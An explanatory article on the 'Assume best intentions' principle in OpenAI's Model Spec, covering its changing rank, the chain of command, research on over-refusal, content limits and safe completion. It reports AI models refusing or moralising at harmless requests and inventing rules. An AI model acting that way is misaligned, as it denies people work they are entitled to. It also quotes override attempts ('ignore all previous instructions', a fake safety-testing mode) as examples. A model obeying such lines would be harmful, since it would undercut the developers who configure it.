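# "Assume Best Intentions": How OpenAI's Model Spec Tells Its Models to Read Users' Requests

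## The Model Spec and its changing wording of the principle

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sets out how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI published the first version on 8 May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since, most heavily in February 2025 and October 2026. One of its instructions is that when a request could mean something harmless or something harmful, the model should assume the harmless meaning and not judge the person asking. OpenAI gave this instruction the heading "Assume best intentions" ("the principle"). The principle addresses the problem that a chatbot cannot tell whether someone asking about shoplifting methods is a shopkeeper or a thief.

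The central sentence barely changed between 2024 and late 2025, but its place in the Model Spec changed a good deal. It went from a default that any developer could switch off to an instruction of the highest rank, and its rank determines how much effect it can have.

### What OpenAI uses the document for

A language model learns how to behave from examples and feedback rather than line-by-line programming. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft as guidance for the researchers and trainers who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people write or rate sample answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, though parts of it came from documentation its trainers already used. OpenAI also intended to find out how far models could learn from the text directly.

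Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described more uses for the document. Staff train models to follow it, test models against it, and consult it when they disagree over whether a behaviour is a fault or intended. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers, and describes behaviour that its models already show or that it expects them to show within about three months.

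A sentence in the Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind a revision or teach something nobody intended, and that it never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in unfamiliar cases. OpenAI ran tests that sampled the whole document, though only in text conversations, and found that its later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

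In its March 2026 account, OpenAI acknowledges that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. With written guidance, the model doesn't have to guess afresh each time. OpenAI also objects to models choosing which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Assuming that users mean well fits well with that outlook.

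### The chain of command

A model receives instructions from several sources, and these can conflict. OpenAI resolves the conflicts with a chain of command, which ranks each instruction by the authority behind it. The ranking has five levels in the Model Spec version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

Root instructions come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies inside it. Users and developers cannot override them, nor can OpenAI through a system message, which is text it may add to a conversation to steer the model. Most root instructions forbid something. System instructions rank next and also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user, such as by age. Developers, the customers who build products on OpenAI's models, rank below that, followed by users, the people who talk to the model. Guidelines rank lowest. They can be overridden implicitly, while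 user-level defaults require an explicit instruction. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing even if it doesn't mention swearing. Web pages, tool outputs and quoted passages have no authority of their own, and the model should treat any commands in them as information.

The model first gathers every instruction that might apply. It then discards any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranking instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that only gives hints, and a pupil tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The developer outranks the pupil, so the model keeps giving hints.

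The principle's rank in the chain of command determines who can switch it off, and the chain as a whole determines which requests the model must refuse, however charitably it reads them.

### May 2024: the first of ten defaults

The first draft used a simpler scheme that divided OpenAI's guidance into objectives (broad aims such as benefiting humanity), rules that no developer or user could override, and defaults that either could override. "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" was the first of the ten defaults.

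A mirror copy titled OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* preserves the section. The section's central rule is that the model "should assume best intentions and shouldn't judge the user or developer". Most of the rest covers how to refuse. A refusal should take a single sentence and "never be preachy", and the model should acknowledge that a request may have nuances it does not understand. In a commentary, OpenAI wrote that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule at stake without assuming anything about the user's intent. In practice, citing rules had come across as accusatory or condescending, and models sometimes made rules up (one had reportedly claimed that it was not allowed to generate images of anthropomorphised fruit). For the time being, OpenAI was training the model to say "can't" and little else, and was "not thrilled with this". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the same guidance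 on refusals in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* when the draft was new, which supports the mirror's wording.

The section contains no instruction against asking about a user's purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Such an instruction would fit the principle, since a model that demands a justification before it will answer is hardly assuming the best. The closest wording is the commentary's remark about intent, which concerns how the model phrases a refusal rather than how it decides to refuse. The next default on the list encouraged questions whenever a request was "markedly unclear". One of the principle's own examples has the model end its answer with a question about the user's product rather than the user's motives.

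Since the principle was a default, a developer could set it aside and build a chatbot that was suspicious of its users. OpenAI described defaults as behaviours that "explicitly yield final control to the developer/user". A similar presumption appeared among the rules, in an exception for translating, summarising or otherwise reworking material supplied by the user, under which the model should assume that the user has the right to provide it.

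### 2025: intellectual freedom and the move to root

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced the version of 12 February 2025 and emphasized intellectual freedom. OpenAI said people should be able to use AI to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions", and that no idea should be off limits for discussion as long as the model does not cause significant harm. OpenAI intended that version's chapter "Stay in bounds" to cover every reason for refusing a request.

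The claim that the list of reasons for refusing is complete probably matters more for the principle than the language about freedom. If a model could decline a request because it looks bad, reading it charitably would be little more than a courtesy. With a complete list, the model needs a listed reason to decline, and its reading of an ambiguous request determines whether it has one. OpenAI accordingly wrote in the principle's section of the 27 October 2025 text that the model should "never refuse a request" unless the chain of command requires it. The February announcement does not quote that section, so the sentence may date from February or from a revision later in the year.

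The sentence is narrower than it may sound, because the chain of command includes developers. The developer of a recipe app, for example, can have the model turn away questions about sport. The sentence only excludes refusals on the model's own initiative. Elsewhere in the October text, OpenAI similarly bars the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an intermediate revision on 12 September 2025. It renamed the top rank from "platform" to "root" and placed it above "system", which had previously been its equal. OpenAI also replaced the terse "can't" of 2024, which had been official policy for about sixteen months, with safe completion. A safe completion helps as far as is safe and leaves out the dangerous detail.

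By 27 October the section had a shorter heading, "Assume best intentions", and was in the chapter on the chain of command. It now opened with three assumptions for ambiguous instructions, roughly that users want what a reasonable person would want, that they mean well, and that they lean weakly towards things like kindness and truth. The section no longer included the rule about one-sentence refusals, but it now had a passage on shoplifting advice that in 2024 had illustrated the rule on obeying the law.

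The 2025 Model Spec kept the core sentence of 2024 word for word but put a condition before it. The sentence now applied when a request was ambiguous and some reasonable interpretations agreed with the Model Spec while others did not. The instruction to assume the best, which was unqualified in the 2024 text, became a way to choose between readings, so it did not apply to a request whose only reasonable reading was forbidden.

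The whole section has root-level authority, yet OpenAI writes that the section's three assumptions "serve as defaults only" and must never override explicit or implicit instructions from higher levels. This appears contradictory, because no level is higher than root.

The principle can have root rank and still give way to what a user says, because the duty to apply the assumptions is separate from the assumptions themselves. The duty has root rank, so nobody can repeal the requirement that the model start from a favourable reading of an ambiguous request. The assumptions carry very little weight, since they only fill gaps in what the developer or the user has made known and no longer apply once somebody supplies the missing information. For example, a user who asks for a merciless roast has displaced any assumption that he would like kindness. Contract law has similar rules. If a sale contract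 gives no delivery date, a court will read in a reasonable time. The parties can avoid that result by writing down a date, but the rule itself remains.

OpenAI does not state this reading explicitly, and the reading leaves at least one case unsettled, where a developer tells the model to treat every user as a suspect. That looks like an ordinary developer instruction if it means the model should do something, such as check credentials before answering, but it contradicts a root section if it means the model should think ill of people.

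The principle's root-level authority does not let it override OpenAI's safety limits. When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction, so it would not help if assuming best intentions directly conflicted with a ban on dangerous content. The section's wording mostly avoids this conflict, because it gives the model its freedom only "beyond the specific limitations" in "Stay in bounds".

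### December 2025 to August 2026: changes around the principle

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which keep the existing safety rules and add stricter guidance. According to OpenAI, the model should refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, and should put prevention and early intervention first when there are credible risks. Signs of danger therefore count more heavily against a charitable reading when the user is a teenager. The release notes describe the other edits as minor and report no change to the principle. In March 2026 OpenAI still cited the section by name, using its example of a business plan for a tobacco company to illustrate a non-judgemental answer.

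A revision of 18 August 2026 dealt with relationships between teenagers and the model, false or unsupported premises in users' questions, and outdated advice for older models. The notes again list no change to the principle, though they mention "a few other small changes".

### October 2026: five values

The reorganisation of 29 October 2026 went much further, rebuilding the guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models now take more consequential actions and must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Ana Maria Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported that OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, and that the model should grasp what people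 want instead of following their words literally. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, noted that OpenAI had cut most of its detailed rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

The chain of command, which contained the principle in 2025, moved into the section on faithfulness. That section also has a new subsection, "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of people's intentions.

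It is unclear what became of the heading "Assume best intentions". It may survive inside the section on faithfulness, or OpenAI may have absorbed it into the guidance on context and on the letter and spirit of instructions. After comparing the old and new texts, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" and found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages piecemeal, so the principle could survive under another name. But he also reported that OpenAI had dropped "kindness" as a stated value, and kindness was part of one of the three assumptions of 2025. The principle's rank cannot safely be inferred either, since "Control and communicate side effects", the section directly before it in 2025, fell from root to user level in this revision.

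If the guidance on context now serves the purpose of the old section, the substance has changed as well as the layout. The 2025 text starts from a presumption about people in general, "an average, reasonable human being", whereas the guidance on context starts from what the model knows about a particular user. A user's remembered job in a laboratory could make an innocent reading of a chemistry question more plausible, and a remembered threat could rule it out. This is a difference of degree, since the 2025 version already told the model to consider user history where available. Mowshowitz adds that the new guidance warns the model not to overgeneralise from context or let it override the details of a request.

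He also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. The 2025 section similarly told the model not to "make strong assumptions about user goals".

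| Version | Heading | Rank | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | Assume best intentions from the user or developer | Default; developers and users could override it | First wording, with no condition attached, plus advice on short refusals |
| 12 February 2025 | Not established | Not established; probably "platform", then the top rank | Commitment to intellectual freedom; a list of refusal grounds meant to be complete |
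| 12 September 2025 | No change on record | "Platform" becomes "root", above "system" | Safe completion replaces the old refusal style |
| 27 October 2025 | Assume best intentions | Root, with assumptions that are "defaults only" | Wording in force by this date: a condition of ambiguity, three assumptions, no refusal unless the chain of command requires it |
| 18 December 2025 | Assume best intentions | No change on record | Extra principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
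| 18 August 2026 | No change on record | No change on record | Guidance on teenagers' relationships with the model and on false premises |
| 29 October 2026 | Not established | Not established | Five values; chain of command and new guidance on context sit under faithfulness to human intent |

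## What the model is told to assume about a request and the person making it

The "Assume best intentions" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lists three "implicit biases" that the model should apply to ambiguous instructions. The model should assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and that they mean well. Unless it has evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that they lean weakly towards self-actualisation, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity.

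Assuming that users have ordinary goals mostly saves time. Someone who pastes in an error message without comment probably wants to know what went wrong, and the model should explain the error without first asking trivial questions. Assuming good intent matters when a request could be read as either innocent or malicious. The assumption about kindness and truth is the vaguest of the three. It probably has little effect on refusals, and seems most useful when the model has to decide something nobody specified, such as the tone of a letter to a neighbour.

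OpenAI attaches the words "unless given evidence to the contrary" only to the assumption about kindness and truth. But elsewhere in the Model Spec, it tells the model to refuse when users indicate that they intend something illicit, so evidence also overrides the assumption of good intent.

### Meaning, motive, manner and refusal

In practice, "assume best intentions" covers a person's motives as well as what they mean, how the model should speak to them, and when it may refuse. OpenAI's examples show how these differ.

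In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user types three words, "legal insider trading". This could be a question about the kinds of insider trading that the law permits, or a clumsy request for a way to make an illegal trade look legal. OpenAI wants the model to explain that company insiders may buy and sell their own firm's shares if they follow the regulator's rules. The bad answer in the example refuses on the grounds that insider trading is illegal and unethical. That answer ignores the word "legal", so it is wrong whatever the user's motive. The explanation would be harmless even if the user were a crook, so the model doesn't need to judge the user's character.

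The request for a tobacco company's business plan is unambiguous. The user wants to sell tobacco, presumably for money, and the dangers of tobacco are common knowledge. Assuming good intentions adds nothing here, because the model would have to write the plan even if it assumed the worst about the tobacco trade. OpenAI objects to the manner of the bad answer, which puts ethical questions ahead of the business model, as if the user had to justify himself first.

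Recent models often moralise when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% objected to the request on ethical grounds, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in no more than 4%. The prompts were harmful, so these figures don't show models insulting innocent people, but OpenAI wants the model to avoid judging or shaming users even when it turns down illicit requests. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, where a lecture is least likely to help, about 40% of the refusals still described the request as wrong.

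A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurance claim goes through faster. The request is clear and the motive is fine, but the model should still decline. It should then offer to explain how to appeal an insurer's decision, find a patient advocate or approach the hospital's billing department. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation. A good motive therefore obliges the model to look for a permissible way to serve the same goal, even though it doesn't make the original request permissible.

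The shoplifting example, unlike these three, depends on whether the user is telling the truth about himself. A user who says he runs a small shop gets a list of common shoplifting methods, without detailed instructions for carrying them out. OpenAI accepts that thieves may misuse such a list.

The model may refuse only where the chain of command requires it, and it should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the model should calculate it without asking whether the user plans to build one. The model may ask about purpose for other reasons. For example, after declining to give out a mayor's private phone number, it can ask why the user wants to get in touch so that it can suggest an official channel.

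Someone who thinks the principle makes the model gullible is objecting to its assumption about users' motives. OpenAI could drop that assumption and keep the rule against moralising, since a model can treat a request as suspect and still respond politely.

### The case for the principle

OpenAI doesn't set out its argument in one place. The reasons scattered through the October text and OpenAI's account of March 2026 amount to something like this:

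1. Most people who send an ambiguous request mean no harm.
2. Refusing them has a real cost.
3. The model cannot verify anyone's motives.
4. OpenAI can deal with misuse by acting against accounts.
5. Refusals repeated at scale may shut some viewpoints out of public life.

OpenAI leaves the claim that most people mean no harm largely implicit and gives no figure for it. The claim is surely true of users as a whole, but the relevant group is the people who send a particular request, and some requests attract wrongdoers. Suppose one user in a thousand means harm, and such users are a hundred times as likely as everyone else to ask a certain question. Then 100 of every 1,099 people who ask it mean harm, or about one in eleven. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A model that reasons from the average user will underestimate the risk of the questions where that risk matters.

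But ten in eleven of the people asking are still innocent. Whether that is enough to justify answering depends on what the eleventh could do with the answer. It probably is enough for a question about shoplifting methods, but not when the answer could help someone do harm with a pathogen. OpenAI handles severe harm with separate limits, which apply however charitably the model reads the request.

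### What refusing harmless requests costs

Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest (2023), a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming wording, as the first dedicated test of the problem.

The leading models now rarely fail the older tests for over-refusal. In August 2026 Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed. The six models refused few prompts from the older tests, but across all the prompts outside the openly harmful group they refused about 4,500 times in some 42,000 attempts. Some of those prompts were controversial, so not every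 refusal was a mistake, but developers may have fixed the kind of mistake the older tests measure without fixing over-refusal in general.

Specialists in some fields fare worse. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 biology prompts, with each protein-design task written in three versions for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%, depending on the model. Caution is defensible in some of these cases, so the researchers also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most dangerous ones. A score of 1 would mean that a model refused every prompt about the most dangerous targets and none about the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six other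 models refused more often overall.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It reached 43.8% for the clearly defensive task of hardening systems against attack.

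*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions in RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none.

The evidence suggests that refusing harmless requests often does little to make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download, and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one test set, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1% on both measures, which shows that a model can be permissive with harmless requests and strict with harmful ones.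 Most of the models tested are small, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop the whole chain of steps when a model works through a long task by itself. Another objection, that a refusal delays the user only a moment because he can rephrase, is therefore less true of such tasks, though it often holds for a person at a keyboard.

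Users' annoyance is a less reliable measure of the harm refusals do. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people an innocent or malicious motive, had them question a chatbot, and asked them to rate its answers. Giving general information without usable detail, which resembles what OpenAI calls safe completion, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference, and people liked full answers even when they were playing someone malicious. So some of the dissatisfaction with refusals comes from people whom a safe system should not answer in full.

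These refusals do real harm, but the principle can prevent only some of them. All of Fable 5's refusals on RareBench were blocks imposed before the model wrote anything, and Jordan also recorded blocks by classifiers, which are separate filters around a model. Telling a model to assume good intentions doesn't affect a filter that blocks the question before the model can answer.

### Motives that the model cannot check

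OpenAI's point that a model can rarely determine a user's intent is hard to dispute, but that uncertainty alone isn't a reason to trust the user. A model that can't distinguish a shopkeeper from a thief has no more reason to trust the user than to suspect them. The point supports assuming good intentions only when combined with the claims that most users are harmless and that refusing them has significant downsides.

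There is good reason not to interrogate people about their purpose. A thief will say that he owns a shop, so the question mainly catches the honest and the careless. Campbell and colleagues found that models can also make the opposite mistake and hold an explanation against the person who offers it. Students who said that they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for those who said nothing of the kind. People may explain themselves more when the task looks worse, but removing the explanations from the same tasks lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves seem to have caused much of the gap. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. The tested models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

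An awkward consequence of OpenAI's approach is that the model should refuse someone who admits to a bad purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone who kept quiet about their purpose. OpenAI reasons that helping after such an admission would implicitly endorse the behaviour. This is more about avoiding complicity than preventing harm, since the user can start a new conversation and leave the admission out.

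### Leaving misuse to account enforcement

OpenAI concedes that the outcome in the shoplifting example is "not ideal" but says that withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical. It considers the problem "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which falls under its usage policies and can lead to action against the user's account.

Relying on enforcement looks like the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI acts after the model has answered, and closing an account doesn't take back what the user has learned. A banned user can often open another account. Most of the misuse also happens where OpenAI can't see it. If a thief reads a list of shoplifting methods and then uses them in a shop, nothing in his chat history distinguishes him from a worried shopkeeper.

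The best reply is that OpenAI can enforce its rules using evidence the model lacks. When OpenAI explains why the model should assume that users have the right to share the material they upload, it notes that the model often has too little context to judge for itself, and it mentions blocking particular requests, watching for unusual activity and responding to reports. A hundred similar questions from one account may reveal a pattern that no single conversation does. OpenAI also uses automated monitoring, and after human review it may refer cases of imminent and serious physical danger to the police. These measures help against persistent abuse but do almost nothing about a single harmful answer, so the argument works only where one bad answer does limited damage.

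### Refusals and public debate

OpenAI's last reason concerns society more than the individual user. The model should not avoid topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". A widely used model gives much the same refusal to everyone who asks, whereas someone refused by one librarian can go to another. In a separate section, "No topic is off limits", OpenAI adds that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a form of agenda, because it favours the status quo. In OpenAI's examples, the model describes the Tiananmen Square massacre plainly and, on request, writes an argument that Stalin was a good leader while acknowledging his crimes.

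Al Hasan and Biswas found that Meta's models make the kind of refusals OpenAI fears. Llama-3-8B declined to help with a website for debatable content and free speech. It also refused to respond to a user who wrote that he was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the answer might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

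But this argument supports only part of the principle. It applies to opinions, histories and arguments, but not to a list of shoplifting methods, because refusing to supply one doesn't remove anyone's viewpoint from public life. For practical instructions, the case for charitable reading has to rest on the fact that most users are harmless and on what they lose when a model refuses them. OpenAI also lets developers limit the protection for commercial reasons. "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so a developer can build a chatbot that never discusses politics.

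## Where the assumption gives way to preventing harm

OpenAI wants the model to withhold some answers from everyone because they are too dangerous to give even to a user whose good intentions are certain. It also wants the model to stop assuming good intentions once a user reveals bad ones, and to give no weight to certain claims that anyone could make.

### Content barred whatever the motive

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reserves "prohibited" for sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce, even when translating or summarising something the user has pasted in. A larger class of "restricted" content includes information hazards, which are detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could hurt people, including any steps towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

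The model may translate or summarise restricted material that the user supplies, because someone who already has a text gains little from a translation of it. But it may not complete or correct instructions meant for harm. OpenAI allows no other exceptions, even when the user has a good purpose, such as asking a historical or informational question or doing research that seems legitimate.

The ban mostly concerns detail, so the model can still discuss the subject. It can say what methamphetamine is made of and why it is dangerous, but not give quantities, temperatures or durations. It should confirm that the US government regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, but refuse to explain how to grow a tiny sample of such an agent into a larger amount. The model should refuse to give a drug recipe even to an honest historian of the drug trade who needs one.

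Mowshowitz found that the reorganisation of October 2026 did not change OpenAI's "red lines", the harms that it says its models should never facilitate, such as terrorism, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. But he found that when OpenAI explains what root-level rules are for, it now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information and breaking the law, which he thought was a change for the worse. According to Newsroom America, minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does.

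### Evidence of bad intent

OpenAI wants the model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but to refuse if the user says he is building the bomb and wants to buy enough explosives. The model also shouldn't decline to help with a bomb and then give the volume of "a sphere" of the same size.

For crimes, the model assumes good intent until the user indicates a bad purpose, but OpenAI sets a lower threshold for self-harm. In one example, a user writes that he has lost his job and can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. He hasn't mentioned suicide, but OpenAI wants the model to express concern and point him to help, and counts directions to a hardware store as a violation. The lower threshold seems right, because a user could die if the model wrongly assumes the request is innocent, and unnecessary concern does little harm.

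The wording of a request can also be evidence of the user's intent. OpenAI wants the model to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. Much of the information is the same, since a shoplifter could try the methods a shopkeeper is warned about. But the first request states a bad purpose, while the shopkeeper's question has an obvious innocent reading.

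OpenAI admits that people may misuse the shopkeeper's answer, but leaves this to account enforcement. It also leaves much spam and fraud to controls outside the model, because these depend on how people use a text after the model has written it. OpenAI makes a similar assumption of good intentions in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November: "We assume the very best of our users".

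### Claims that the model does not take on trust

OpenAI's policy forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. Suppose a 41-year-old father of two daughters tells the model that he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks it to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to decline to tailor its persuasion to him, even though his request seems harmless, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy" by posing as the person they want to manipulate.

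The model should still offer the father neutral information related to his interests, including his daughters, along with the general case for the other candidate. Refusing outright would violate the Model Spec. OpenAI also allows the model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a broad audience.

The model can't check the shopkeeper's story either, yet it answers him. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two cases differ, but the reason is probably what a liar would get. Someone posing as the shopkeeper gets a list of well-known methods without the operational detail, while someone posing as the father would get exactly what the policy forbids, a political message built around another person's life. If the father is honest, the model's caution denies him only the tailoring.

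OpenAI also does not want the model to provide restricted content because of other claims. The model should ignore a message announcing a "special safety testing mode", even if it arrives as a system message, and should not comply because of a warning that thousands will die unless it cooperates.

### A numerical example

A simple inequality makes the trade-off clearer. Answering a type of request is worthwhile when

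(1 − p) × B > p × u × H

Here p is the share of people asking who mean harm, B is the benefit of the answer to each of the others, u is the added chance that an ill-meaning person causes harm because of the answer, and H is the size of that harm. The left side is the average benefit per request, and the right side is the average harm.

The numbers in the table are invented. In both cases, one asker in ten is assumed to mean harm, and the unit throughout is the benefit one shopkeeper gets from an answer.

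| | Common shoplifting methods | Detailed weapon instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share who mean harm (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Benefit to each of the others (B) | 1 | 10 |
| Added chance of harm (u) | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Size of the harm (H) | 20 | 10,000,000 |
| Average benefit, (1 − p) × B | 0.9 | 9 |
| Average harm, p × u × H | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Better choice | Answer | Refuse |

With the same proportion p of people who mean harm, the model should answer about shoplifting but refuse the weapon instructions, even though the weapon instructions are ten times as useful to an honest person and fifty times less likely to lead to harm. The expected benefit and harm are equal when p = B / (B + u × H). With these numbers, the model could discuss shoplifting if fewer than half the people asking were thieves, but should withhold the weapon instructions if more than about one person in a thousand meant harm.

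OpenAI's limits affect different terms of the inequality. Content bans apply where H is so large that even a tiny p is too much. A stated bad purpose raises p towards 1, and leaving out operational detail lowers u. The father's account of himself does little to lower p, because a manipulator would tell the same story.

The inequality doesn't explain every rule. For the volume of a sphere, u is close to zero because the formula is in school textbooks, so refusing the self-declared bomb-maker makes sense only if the model's complicity matters in itself. Nobody knows u or H precisely for a weapon, which is a reason to settle such cases by a fixed rule rather than have the model estimate both values in each conversation.

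### Safe completion

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this could fail, using two prompts that asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material.

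The OpenAI researchers shifted from judging the user's apparent intent to judging whether the answer is safe. Their test for illicit requests is "meaningful facilitation", meaning whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The test allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not highly actionable or targeted help.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that apply OpenAI's written safety policy. It learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model's answers receive a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, each between 0 and 1. The reward r is their product:

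r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer scores zero for safety, so it earns no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. With invented numbers, a detailed answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety earns 0.18, while a general overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6. Suggesting a safe alternative also counts as helpful, so the model can earn a good reward even when it has to refuse.

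Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and another model graded the answers. In the first comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

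Its failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained on refusals. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

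The controlled comparison is the better evidence, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training. Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model gained more than a point on a four-point scale, but on that scale a flat refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets at least one point more. The researchers also found slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though they think these failures were probably less severe.

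Safe completion makes the user's motive matter less, which can also work against honest users. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the pyrotechnic material and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, so a licensed fireworks technician would have got more from o3. Intent still matters, though. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give other people.

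Later researchers have kept the constructive answer, but some still have the model refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusal towards explanations and useful alternatives as the model writes it.

### Verified access and age prediction

In cybersecurity, defenders often need the same details as attackers, so a general answer may be useless to them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or planning to break into it. In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that gives vetted users more freedom for defensive work. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access.

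OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May. In its example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. With default access, a filter may flag the conversation, or the model may refuse to write the exploit and offer defensive tools such as a scanner for affected versions. A verified defender gets the working attack, but if they then ask the model to run it against a live target, it offers only defensive checks. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists who have passed stricter verification, runs the attack. Even verified defenders can't get help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

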